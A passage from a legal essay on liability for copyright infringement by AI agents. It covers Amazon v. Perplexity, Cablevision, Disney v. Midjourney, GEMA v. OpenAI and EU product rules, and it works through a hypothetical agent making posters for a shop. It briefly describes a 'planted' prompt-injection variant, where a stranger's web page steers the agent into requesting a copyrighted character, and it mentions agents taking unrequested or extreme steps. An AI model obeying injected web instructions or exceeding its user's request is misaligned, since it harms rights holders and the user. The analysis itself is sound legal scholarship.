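On 4 August the three judges lifted the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), another law firm's account, explains their reasoning. They first found that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, not Perplexity itself. They then held that Perplexity does not use the Assistant as its own tool for getting in, because the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not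 the same as entering. They also held that the Assistant could not be the one gaining access, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so and that word means a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The anti-hacking law is mainly criminal, and its words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using such a browser. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges held that it still concerns the person who gains access or causes it, so the claim under it was equally weak.

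Two earlier cases had reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for accessing Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges here said that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power Ventures was the one gaining access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a trial court found no access where a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than passively collect data, but here too its company's servers never contacted the website.

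The outcome therefore depended on the agent's route through the user's browser. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use, and Ropes & Gray warns that the result might be different for an agent that contacts a site directly. This distinction is awkward, since a user who asks for a kettle wants the same thing whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre, but it follows from the statute, which is about entering computers.

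The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling as narrow but correct. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on that post, asked where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not liable. The court held that the user is the one who gains access, but it did not hold that the user had done anything wrong.

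Goldman also recalled a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Under a broad reading of the new decision, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers instead. Goldman suspects that courts will end up considering how much a supplier helps its users, and will treat the supplier as the one acting once that help passes some undefined point.

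On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider that month's ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court refused on 10 September. The ruling stands, and the case returns to the trial court.

### Why the ruling is only an analogy for copyright

A lawyer for an agent developer can't simply replace "accesses" with "copies" in the opinion, because the statutes are too different. In a civil copyright suit, direct liability doesn't depend on the defendant's intent, so the fear of turning ordinary users into criminals, which helped Perplexity, has much less force. If anything, strict liability makes it more serious to find that the user is the one who acts, because that finding nearly settles a copyright case against them.

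The facts of *Amazon v. Perplexity* also differ from those of the poster example. A Comet user who asks for something from Amazon knows that the Assistant will go there, so Amazon was objecting to an act that the user had requested. In three of the four poster variants, the shop owner never requested the disputed choice. The case therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for a choice that the agent made on its own.

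The network route may also help the studio's case. Many agents run on the developer's servers and call the image service from there. If the location of the connection mattered in copyright, it would suggest that the developer made the request and the image service made the copy. Only the posting resembles Comet, and only if the agent works through the owner's browser and seller account.

### Machines that copy on command

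A separate line of copyright cases deals with who acts when a machine does the work. In *Netcom*, the 1995 newsgroup case, the judge compared the internet provider to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. The owner is not the one copying, even when customers copy whole novels.

*Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008) took this much further. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that stored customers' recordings on the company's central computers instead of in a box under the television. The owners of the programmes sued for direct infringement only. The appeals court in New York held that the customer who chose a programme and pressed "record" made the copy. Cablevision decided which channels were available for recording, but the court thought that too remote from any particular copy to displace the customer as its maker.

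Perplexity relies heavily on *Cablevision* and has used the argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica, the newspapers and CNN. In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the newspapers in April, Perplexity says that users press the button and its "answer engine" automatically executes. Many of the prompts in the complaints asked for a specific article, and Perplexity says the newspapers engineered them for the lawsuit. For those prompts, the comparison with *Cablevision* is fairly good, because whoever typed them had picked out the work, as Cablevision's customers did.

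In the same brief, Perplexity makes a concession that weakens this view when it is applied to agents. It accepts that a system's operator can be directly liable if the system makes unlawful copies without a user's request, and cites *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016). MP3tunes ran an online locker for people's music, and its system also fetched album covers that users had not specifically requested. The appeals court found volitional conduct by the company. An agent that adds a film character to a poster when the user did not ask for one looks quite similar.

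Another passage in *Cablevision* is just as awkward for the user-liability view. The court distinguished between asking a human employee to make a copy and commanding a system that automatically obeys, and it treated the customer as the one who makes the copy only in the second case. An agent falls between the two, because it has no will that a court would recognise, yet it turns a vague goal into specific requests that the user never sees. The user-liability view holds only if the agent counts as a system that automatically obeys, however much it decides.

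Two later Supreme Court decisions weaken the cable case as a general rule. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a company streamed broadcast television to subscribers, and its equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked on a programme. The Court still held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. That reasoning concerned public performance, not copying, but it shows that the person who clicks is not always the only one who acts. The second decision, *Cox*, greatly narrowed contributory liability. The *Cablevision* judges had found it easier to spare the company because that liability was available against suppliers.

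### What contract law and agents' terms say

Contract law already treats software as the tool of the person who uses it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If the owner's agent buys fifty poster frames from a supplier's automated shop, the owner can't escape the contract merely by saying that nobody at the shop had looked at the order. The drafters' official comment gives the same reason as the user-liability view, that a program is a tool of whoever uses it and that person is generally responsible for the results.

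This rule protects someone who dealt with the agent in good faith and needs to know that the deal is binding, but the studio made no deal with anyone. Section 14 also doesn't settle who commits a wrong against an outsider. Nor did the drafters treat the tool comparison as permanent. In the same comment, they recognise that software might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and they leave courts free to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

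The contract rule can still make the owner liable indirectly. Marketplaces commonly require sellers to promise that they have the rights to what they list. If an agent accepts those terms and posts the character, the owner may have broken that promise, even if the owner never saw the picture.

Users also accept responsibility when they agree to AI companies' terms. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 made the user "responsible for Content", meaning both input and output, and required the user to ensure that it broke no law. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 made users responsible for the actions Claude takes, while warning that those actions might not turn out as intended.

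These clauses bind only the people who agree to them, so they can't stop the studio from suing the developer. They can determine whether the owner or the developer ultimately bears a loss, and some companies promise to cover certain customers' losses. But the clauses are weak evidence of who ought to be responsible, because the company wrote them and the owner could only accept them or go elsewhere.

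### How the view fits the four variants

The view almost perfectly fits the variant in which the owner names the character and orders a picture of it, and the agent only passes the order on. Holding the owner directly liable needs no new law. It also seems fair, since the owner had all the information needed to see the problem.

The agent-named variant is harder for this view because *MP3tunes* suggests that courts may not treat an extra the user never requested as the user's copy. A defender of user liability can reply that people delegate a job because they don't want to specify every detail, and that they accept the details when they accept the result. This argument supports holding the user responsible for an ugly poster more strongly than for an unlawful one, because a person who delegates a lawful task doesn't normally accept that the other party will break the law in doing it.

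The unnamed variant is harder still, because not even the agent asked for the character. The only basis for blaming the owner for making that copy is that the owner started the process, whereas Netcom's subscriber chose the material he posted.

The view is hardest to defend in the planted variant, where the owner's agent requested the character on a stranger's instructions. Treating the copy as the owner's act is like blaming someone for a page that a stranger slipped into the photocopier's tray. The owner did send the agent out to read the web, and might be careless for using an agent that acts on whatever it finds there. But being careless is a different ground for liability from making the copy oneself.

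The view is much more convincing for posting the content than for making it. An owner who approves the finished listing has little basis for disputing liability, and even an owner whose agent posted without approval had requested a listing.

### Blame for the nearest person

Critics of user liability say that it punishes whoever is closest to the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what the system did. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

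The shop owner is in a similar position, because the agent and the image service make choices that the owner usually can't see. The owner's benefit isn't a reason to hold only the owner liable either, since the developer and the image service are usually paid too.

Defenders of the view answer that the owner has two kinds of control that matter. One is checking the poster before it goes on sale. This reply is strong for a famous character, which most people would recognise, but weak for a minor illustrator's drawing or an obscure photograph, where nothing in the picture would alert a careful shopkeeper. In *Copyright-Bench*, people without legal training often missed a copyright notice even though it was in the file. The owner also can't check unless the product stops for approval, which is the developer's decision. And an owner who has to research the origin of every picture has lost much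 of the reason for using an agent.

The other kind of control is choosing a better agent. If users bore the losses, they would have a reason to prefer agents that avoid infringement, and developers would have a reason to build them. That works only if buyers can tell which agents infringe less. Hui and colleagues' benchmark compared AI models in a test setting, so a shop owner can't learn from it how often a finished product infringes. A business that buys thousands of agent subscriptions can demand tests and negotiate terms, but a single shop mostly can't. The reply is much stronger for large users than for small ones.

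Copyright law holds even innocent infringers liable, which is probably the best defence this view has left. A magazine that prints a freelancer's photograph is liable if the freelancer stole it, however convincing the freelancer's assurances were. Courts can lower the minimum statutory damages from $750 to $200 per work for an infringer who had no reason to suspect infringement. On this reasoning, the shop owner is liable in the same way as the magazine. But the magazine can sue the freelancer, who made the copy and often promised that the work was original. The shop owner can sue only the developer, whose terms may already have made the owner responsible for the agent's actions.

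## The view that the agent developer should answer

The terms the shop owner accepted don't bind the studio, so the studio can still argue that the agent's developer should pay. It can first argue that the developer had more control, because the developer decided how the agent works and the owner only typed one sentence about a poster.

The developer can also correct a fault for every customer at once. In Hui and colleagues' shop tasks, a short reminder to respect copyright sharply cut the rate at which models picked copyrighted pictures. A shop owner would have to know that the reminder helps and remember to use it, whereas the developer can put it in the agent's standing instructions for every shop.

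The developer also earns money from the owner, and it can cover occasional claims by raising its prices slightly or buying insurance. A small shop may be unable to pay, since statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work even when the infringement is not wilful.

Gabison and Xian connect this view with the idea from law and economics that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Users may be unable to tell that an agent has a defect, and those who can tell may be unable to change how it works.

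### Who could prevent the harm, and who could pay

Kolt proposes a test that captures most of this argument. Many companies contribute to an agent, and if courts looked only for the one most to blame, each could point to the agent's autonomy. Kolt would instead have courts consider how able each party was to prevent the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A court could look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical staff and money.

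In the poster case, the developer meets every part of the test. The owner saw no test results, couldn't alter the agent and may have little money. But different facts would change the answer. If a shop-software firm had connected the agent to an image service with no filters, that firm, as the deployer, might have been the party that could most easily have prevented the poster. A large retailer that adapts an agent for its own use looks more like a developer than like the shop owner. Someone may also meet only half of the test, such as a student who wrote the agent and could have fixed it but has no money.

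Kolt recommends how to allocate liability, but a studio can't sue a developer just for failing the test. The studio needs an existing legal claim, or a new one that courts or legislatures are willing to create.

### The employer analogy

Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers are liable for their employees' wrongs even when the employers themselves aren't at fault. A victim must show that the wrongdoer was an employee, which depends mainly on the employer's right to control the work, and that the employee was acting in the course of the job. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for applying this rule to AI, treating a human or company as the employer and the software as the employee.

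One reason to hold the developer liable is that an AI agent owns nothing and can never pay for the damage it does. Respondeat superior developed partly because employees often can't pay either. Another reason is that a company that pays for every accident has to consider whether a risky activity is worth its costs. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to cut back on the activity. An agent developer that had to pay for every accident might decide that its product should not post listings unsupervised at all.

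Lior thinks the second requirement is always met. A delivery driver who causes a crash on a private errand may be outside the job, but an agent has no errands of its own. If anything, it may take extreme measures to finish what it was told to do.

Choosing the employer is the hard part. Lior would pick whoever has the greatest capacity to monitor and guide the agent, case by case, and expects this to be the designer or manufacturer more often in the technology's early years and the owner or operator more often later. Several parties with control would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them. Three of the article's examples bear on the poster:

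- A shopping mall's security robot runs over a small child. The mall sent the robot on patrol and can monitor it, so the mall is the likely employer, but a designer who knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software shares the liability.
- A company follows a hiring algorithm's discriminatory recommendations. If the company chose what the algorithm should look for, it answers alone. If the designer had built those criteria in, there is a better case for sharing.
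- A stranger hacks an AI system and causes harm. The hacker is responsible but hard to find, and the owner had little power to prevent the attack, so the designer or manufacturer is the better target.

The planted variant closely resembles the hacking example, because a stranger's web page steered the agent and only the developer could have made the agent resistant. The agent-named variant resembles the hiring algorithm with built-in criteria, since the request for a famous character came from the developer's product. An owner who approved the listing would resemble the company that followed the recommendation, and would probably share the liability.

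The analogy has a gap because ordinary respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a wrong the employee committed, and the law doesn't yet treat software as able to commit one. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can close this gap without making the agent a legal person. They would attribute its conduct to people under agency law and use a list of factors to decide when to treat that conduct as intentional. Even if a court accepted this, it would help a studio very little with contributory liability after *Cox*, because one agent's choice of a film character for one shop is almost no evidence of what the company intended.

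Basing liability on control is also risky. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warned that operators of AI programs could escape liability by failing to control them. Lior's version partly avoids this problem because it bases liability on the capacity to control the agent, which a developer keeps even if it chooses not to supervise its product.

### Reasonable care instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many laws depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so a company might escape them by giving a job to a program that intends nothing. They suggest that a court could either presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, or disregard intent and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Courts already do both with humans.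 They treat someone who knows that an injury is practically certain as having intended it, and they judge drivers by how a reasonable driver would have acted, whatever they were thinking.

They also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of intent, and why that reason doesn't apply to software. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people would be afraid to say things that are true. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. This argument is convincing for the program but less so for its developer, which can be afraid of lawsuits and make its agents overcautious as a result.

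They conclude from this that nobody should owe a lower duty of care by using an AI agent where they might have used a human. This principle applies to the shop owner as well as the developer, since the owner used an agent in place of a designer.

They describe the developer's duties most clearly when discussing defamation, where they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. In their view, designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, keep updating the system, and warn users where the risk is high, though a warning wouldn't excuse a bad design. When one AI agent writes the prompt for another model, as in the agent-named variant, they would apply this product approach to the prompting agent as well.

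For copyright, Ayres and Balkin propose a different rule. An AI company could claim fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering prompts and outputs and removing content when copyright owners ask. A company that had done enough would be protected without a trial over each picture, so a studio would lose if it sued over a character that got past a good filter. The proposal is therefore more lenient than the strict rule for direct infringers. It would also be hard to extend reasonable care to contributory liability, which now requires intent.

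### Negligent design and product liability

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable harm. Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's behaviour. Gabison and Xian list defects in manufacture, design and warnings as the three kinds in US law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose screw, and seldom applies to software because the developer copies it exactly. For design defects, courts often weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which makes the claim similar to negligence.

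The developer could make the poster agent safer by adding the reminder about copyright, comparing the agent's prompts with a list of well-known characters, keeping instructions on web pages from changing the task, or making the agent wait for the owner's approval before it publishes. The reminder is probably the cheapest change. A developer that had added it could argue that it had acted reasonably, even though the models that Hui and colleagues tested still made some infringing choices with the reminder.

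Two obstacles remain in the United States. First, courts may treat an agent as a service, and service providers are usually liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, so the most independent agents might escape the strictest rule. Second, product liability law traditionally covers injury to people and damage to property, but the studio's loss is a licence fee.

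### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a developer sued in California can't avoid these claims by blaming the agent's autonomy. The statute, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defines AI broadly enough to cover the image service as well as the agent.

The statute still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill would keep out such evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify the point. The developer of the poster agent therefore can't argue that "the agent did it", but it can argue that nobody would have expected a film character in response to this request, or that the owner should have looked at the listing.

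The committee knew of no case in which the banned defence had succeeded. It cited Air Canada, which had told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars. Air Canada was using the chatbot in its business, so the case supports deployer liability at least as much as developer liability. AB 316 creates no new claim against either a deployer or a developer, so the victim still has to prove every element of an existing claim.

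### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that software is a product, however the supplier delivers it, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking account of foreseeable use and some foreseeable misuse. Warnings can't make up for a dangerous design. A security weakness can count as a defect, which matters for the planted variant.

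The rules also help a victim who can't inspect how the agent works. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely.

Member states must write the Directive into their national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

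All this does almost nothing for the studio, because only a natural person can claim. The Directive also covers only three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes; and loss of data that isn't used professionally. A freelance illustrator is a natural person, but copying a drawing doesn't damage it, and the illustrator's lost income is pure economic loss, which doesn't qualify.

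Someone whose face an agent puts into a sexual image has a better claim, provided the distress amounts to a medically recognised illness. The claimant would have to show that the agent was defective, rather than the picture, because the Directive excludes information and the content of digital files. A defamed person would also need to have such an illness, since the Directive doesn't list injury to reputation among the kinds of damage it covers. The Directive doesn't affect claims under other national laws, so European copyright owners keep the claims they have.

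### Why a state negligence claim probably fails for copying

American copyright owners face a different barrier. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to those under copyright. Courts generally let a state claim survive only if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Breach of contract claims often survive because they depend on a promise, but negligence claims usually don't, because a claim that someone carelessly allowed copying is still about copying.

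In 2012, two federal trial courts held that copyright law displaced negligence claims against internet account holders accused of carelessly letting someone else use their connections for piracy. Adult film companies brought both cases, *Liberty Media v. Tabora* in New York and *AF Holdings v. Doe* in California. Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither case involved AI, but a developer accused of carelessly building an agent is in much the same position as those defendants. If such claims were allowed, any studio could get around the intent requirement in *Cox* by adding a negligence claim under state law. State product liability claims over copying would very likely fail for the same reason.

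Federal copyright law displaces much less outside copyright cases. Defamation claims protect reputation, and most claims over sexual images protect privacy or dignity, rather than the right to copy. The view that the developer should answer is therefore much stronger for such content than for copyright, where people have argued about it most.

For the poster, the studio would have to use copyright law itself. It could try copyright's own version of vicarious liability, or it could argue that the developer made the copy, citing *MP3tunes*, the case about album covers. The second argument is stronger against a developer that also runs the image generator than against one that only sends requests to another company's service.

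The next table shows how well each route fits the facts of the four variants, leaving aside the limits on loss and the effect of federal law.

| Route to the developer | Owner-named | Agent-named | Unnamed | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer analogy | Weak: the owner directed the choice | Good, perhaps shared with an owner who approved the listing | Weak: the agent's request was harmless | Good: only the developer could have resisted the attack |
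| Reasonable care | Possible if the agent ignored obvious signs that there was no licence | Good | Possible if checking finished pictures is cheap | Good if the developer knew of such attacks |
| Design defect | Weak: a shop with a licence could make the same request | Good if a safer design was available | Mainly a claim against the image service | Good: a security weakness |
| Ability to prevent and pay | Shared with the owner | Developer | Image service first, then developer | Developer |

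The developer is the natural defendant in the agent-named and planted variants, where holding the owner liable seemed least fair. In the unnamed variant, the developer did little more than the owner, except that it failed to look at the picture that came back.

### Small developers and open-source software

A rule designed with OpenAI in mind would also apply to two people selling an agent that makes posters. They can't build a filter for every film character, and one judgment could close their business. Kolt describes a related problem. Agency law expects more care from agents with special skills, so a specialised agent might face a higher standard than a general one. Large companies could respond by leaving specialised agents to smaller firms that make less reliable ones.

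Lior would answer that the responsible party can buy insurance, and that an insurer will charge more for an agent that posts without asking. This helps only if insurers will cover AI and can estimate the risk. Another reply is that a reasonable-care standard can take account of what a precaution costs, but this gives the studio less protection when the developer is small.

Open-source software needs separate treatment because its developers often earn nothing from it and can't withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. The European Union exempts free and open-source software from its product liability rules if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the software. This seems sensible because it puts the cost on the first business to make money from the agent. But if the shop owner downloads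 a free agent and runs it on the shop's computer, there is no such business, and the studio can only pursue the owner.

### Users who provoke the result

Some users work hard to get restricted content, as Perplexity says the newspapers suing it did. If a shop owner spent an evening finding wording that got past the filters, it would be strange to hold the developer liable for the result.

Ayres and Balkin would still hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, at least in defamation, because any reasonable designer knows that some people will use a language model to defame others. They would also hold the user liable for publishing the result. They would treat someone who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure as having acted with actual malice, the state of mind the law requires in such cases.

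The sensible reading is that misuse raises the standard a developer must meet only up to a point. A developer should expect users to type a character's name and should have some response ready, but it shouldn't have to stop everyone determined to get around it. Under AB 316 the developer may present evidence of the user's fault, and the EU rules count misuse as foreseeable only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

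### Outputs that nobody can predict

Developers' most serious objection is that they can't know what their agents will do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes systems whose outcomes neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate. Gabison and Xian explain that this is a commercial problem because providers who don't know how customers will use their agents can't estimate the risk they would be accepting. Negligence law seems to support developers, since it covers only foreseeable harm.

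Whether the developer could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically the harm is described. Nobody at the developer could have predicted that this shop would get this character on this day, but anyone who has read tests of image models and shopping agents can predict that an agent making thousands of posters will sometimes produce a protected character. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries that AI agents cause, argues that excusing a developer because the exact path to the harm was new misplaces responsibility. Kolt goes further and doubts whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents at all while their behaviour is so hard to predict.

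Under EU rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the product causes, unless it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove that defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence should fail everywhere for well-documented failures, such as a famous character appearing in a generic poster.

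### A duty to build agents that refuse

A developer that can't predict an agent's behaviour may still be able to constrain it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Under a legal duty along these lines, courts could ask whether the agent had a working check for unlawful conduct and whether that check should have caught the conduct at issue. Those questions are more definite than whether the developer was careful in general.

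Such a duty is easiest to apply to child sexual abuse material, which an agent can always refuse to produce because no permission can make it lawful. Whether the poster infringes copyright depends on whether the shop has a licence, which the agent cannot tell from the request. An agent that refused every famous character would fail licensed shops, while one that never asked would keep producing infringing posters. A better duty for copyright would be to ask the shop owner about a licence before ordering the picture. An owner who falsely said yes would then have little ground for blaming the developer.

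## The view that the generation service or hosting platform should answer

Even if an agent's developer does everything right, the agent can ask for "a science-fiction poster" and receive a picture of a film character. The image service chose the data that taught its model what the character looks like, produced the copy on its computers, and could have checked the picture before sending it. It can run the same check whether the request came from the shop owner, the agent or a hostile web page.

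The marketplace has similar control over the poster's spread. It can remove a listing for every visitor at once, even if nobody knows how the character got into the picture.

There are also far fewer image services and large marketplaces than shops and agent developers. One good filter at a popular image service covers every agent that calls the service, including agents whose developers couldn't afford a filter of their own. The view has also gained a legal advantage since *Cox*, because a service that makes the copy itself is a direct infringer, and the studio doesn't have to prove intent or find somebody else who infringed.

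### Disney v. Midjourney

The main American test of this argument is the litigation against Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator. Disney and Universal sued in a Los Angeles federal court in June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed its own suit in September. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) compares the service to a vending machine for unauthorised copies.

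The studios allege that Midjourney infringed directly when it copied their works to train its models, and that it infringes again whenever it generates, displays or distributes a picture of one of their characters. They connect the two claims by arguing that training leaves the works "embodied in the model", which would mean that Midjourney supplies the character and the subscriber only requests it.

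The vending machine comparison is a partial answer to the volition defence, because the owner stocked the machine even though the customer presses the button. However, Cablevision also chose which channels its customers could record, and it still escaped direct liability. The studios' better argument is that Midjourney often adds costumes, props and backgrounds that the prompt didn't specify, whereas Cablevision customers got exactly the programme they had picked.

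Some of their evidence closely matches the unnamed variant of the poster case. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, tested prompts on Midjourney's version 6 and published the results in January 2024. "Animated toys" produced characters from *Toy Story*, and the single word "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa. A prompt for a "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" produced R2-D2 and C-3PO, although "protocol droid" is itself a *Star Wars* term. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the user always chooses what the machine copies.

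The studios plead secondary liability only as a fallback, in case Midjourney persuades the court that its subscribers are the direct infringers. For vicarious liability, they argue that Midjourney can control what subscribers make because it picks the training data and already refuses prompts for nudity and violence. They say it profits because the characters attract subscribers and it charges more for plans that allow more pictures.

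Disney and Universal's contributory claim relies partly on warning letters they sent before suing, and on Midjourney's failure to take simple precautions afterwards. Those were good arguments in 2025, but they count for much less after *Cox*. The studios also allege that Midjourney promoted its service with their characters, which could still support inducement.

Midjourney defends itself against Disney and Universal in the three companies' *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). It says that users, not the company, prompt the tool, and that the vast majority of the more than one billion pictures they have made have nothing to do with the studios. It argues that many of the others are commentary or non-commercial fan art, and that some may be the work of the studios' own employees and contractors. It also argues that training on publicly available pictures is fair use.

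In the same filing, the studios say that after Midjourney added a video feature in 2025, it refused for a while to animate some pictures of their characters, then dropped the restriction about two months later. If that is right, Midjourney could build a filter for famous characters, but this doesn't show how well the filter worked or how many lawful requests it refused.

The two sides also disagree about how much staged examples prove. Midjourney asked to see the prompts that hadn't given the studios material for their complaint, because these might have shown how much effort the examples took. In June 2026 the court refused to order the studios to disclose them, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). In a British case against Stability AI, the judge gave less weight to pictures made by the claimant's investigators than to evidence of what ordinary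 users got, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). A poster that an agent made for a real shop would be much better evidence than the studios' examples or the investigators' pictures.

### Midjourney's motion under Cox

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the contributory claim on the written pleadings alone. It argued that nothing shows it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The studios answered in August that their complaints contain many allegations of intent and that the motion doesn't address vicarious liability, according to *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (MLex, 2026). Midjourney replied that the studios relied on conclusory allegations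 and the conduct of third parties. Those third parties may be the Reddit users whose posts of Marvel pictures and prompts appear in the complaint.

The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). By then, a magistrate judge had approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with the data for its video model. Those files could help the studios show that a character came from Midjourney rather than the subscriber's imagination.

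Even if Midjourney won this motion completely, it would still face the direct and vicarious claims. A ruling on it therefore can't settle whether the service makes the copy, which is the most important question for agents.

Another Los Angeles judge has let the same theories go forward against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. As Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains, the court found that the studios' samples plausibly showed the service readily producing infringing images when prompted. It also allowed the contributory claim, because MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters. According to *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the company had also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". That is much stronger evidence of encouragement than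 anything the studios have alleged against Midjourney, so the MiniMax ruling is a poor guide to Judge Kronstadt's decision. The MiniMax ruling also rests on allegations that the studios have yet to prove.

### What courts abroad have decided

Courts in Germany, Britain and China have already had to decide whether the service or its users are liable. The clearest ruling for this view comes from Munich. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the regional court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

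OpenAI had argued that the person who types the prompt produces the output. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court rejected this because OpenAI had selected the training data and designed and run the system, while the prompts merely set off the model's internal processes. The court also held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction too. It accepted that removing the lyrics might be technically hard but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement.

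Under the Munich court's reasoning, the image service would be liable in all four variants of the poster case, even the one where the owner names the character, as long as the request was simple. The result might differ if the user described the character in great detail. The judgment isn't final, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case tracker entry, lists an appeal as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

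A week before that ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claims over training and outputs during the trial, so the judge did not decide who makes the copy when a user asks the model for a photograph. She did rule on a trade mark claim over early versions of the model, which sometimes produced pictures with garbled Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The judge disagreed, citing Stability's control over the training data, and found some infringement, which she described as historic and extremely limited.

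The watermark is a good comparison for a film character the user didn't ask for, since hardly anyone wants a watermark on their picture. Trade mark and copyright law have different tests, though, so the comparison can't support a copyright claim by itself.

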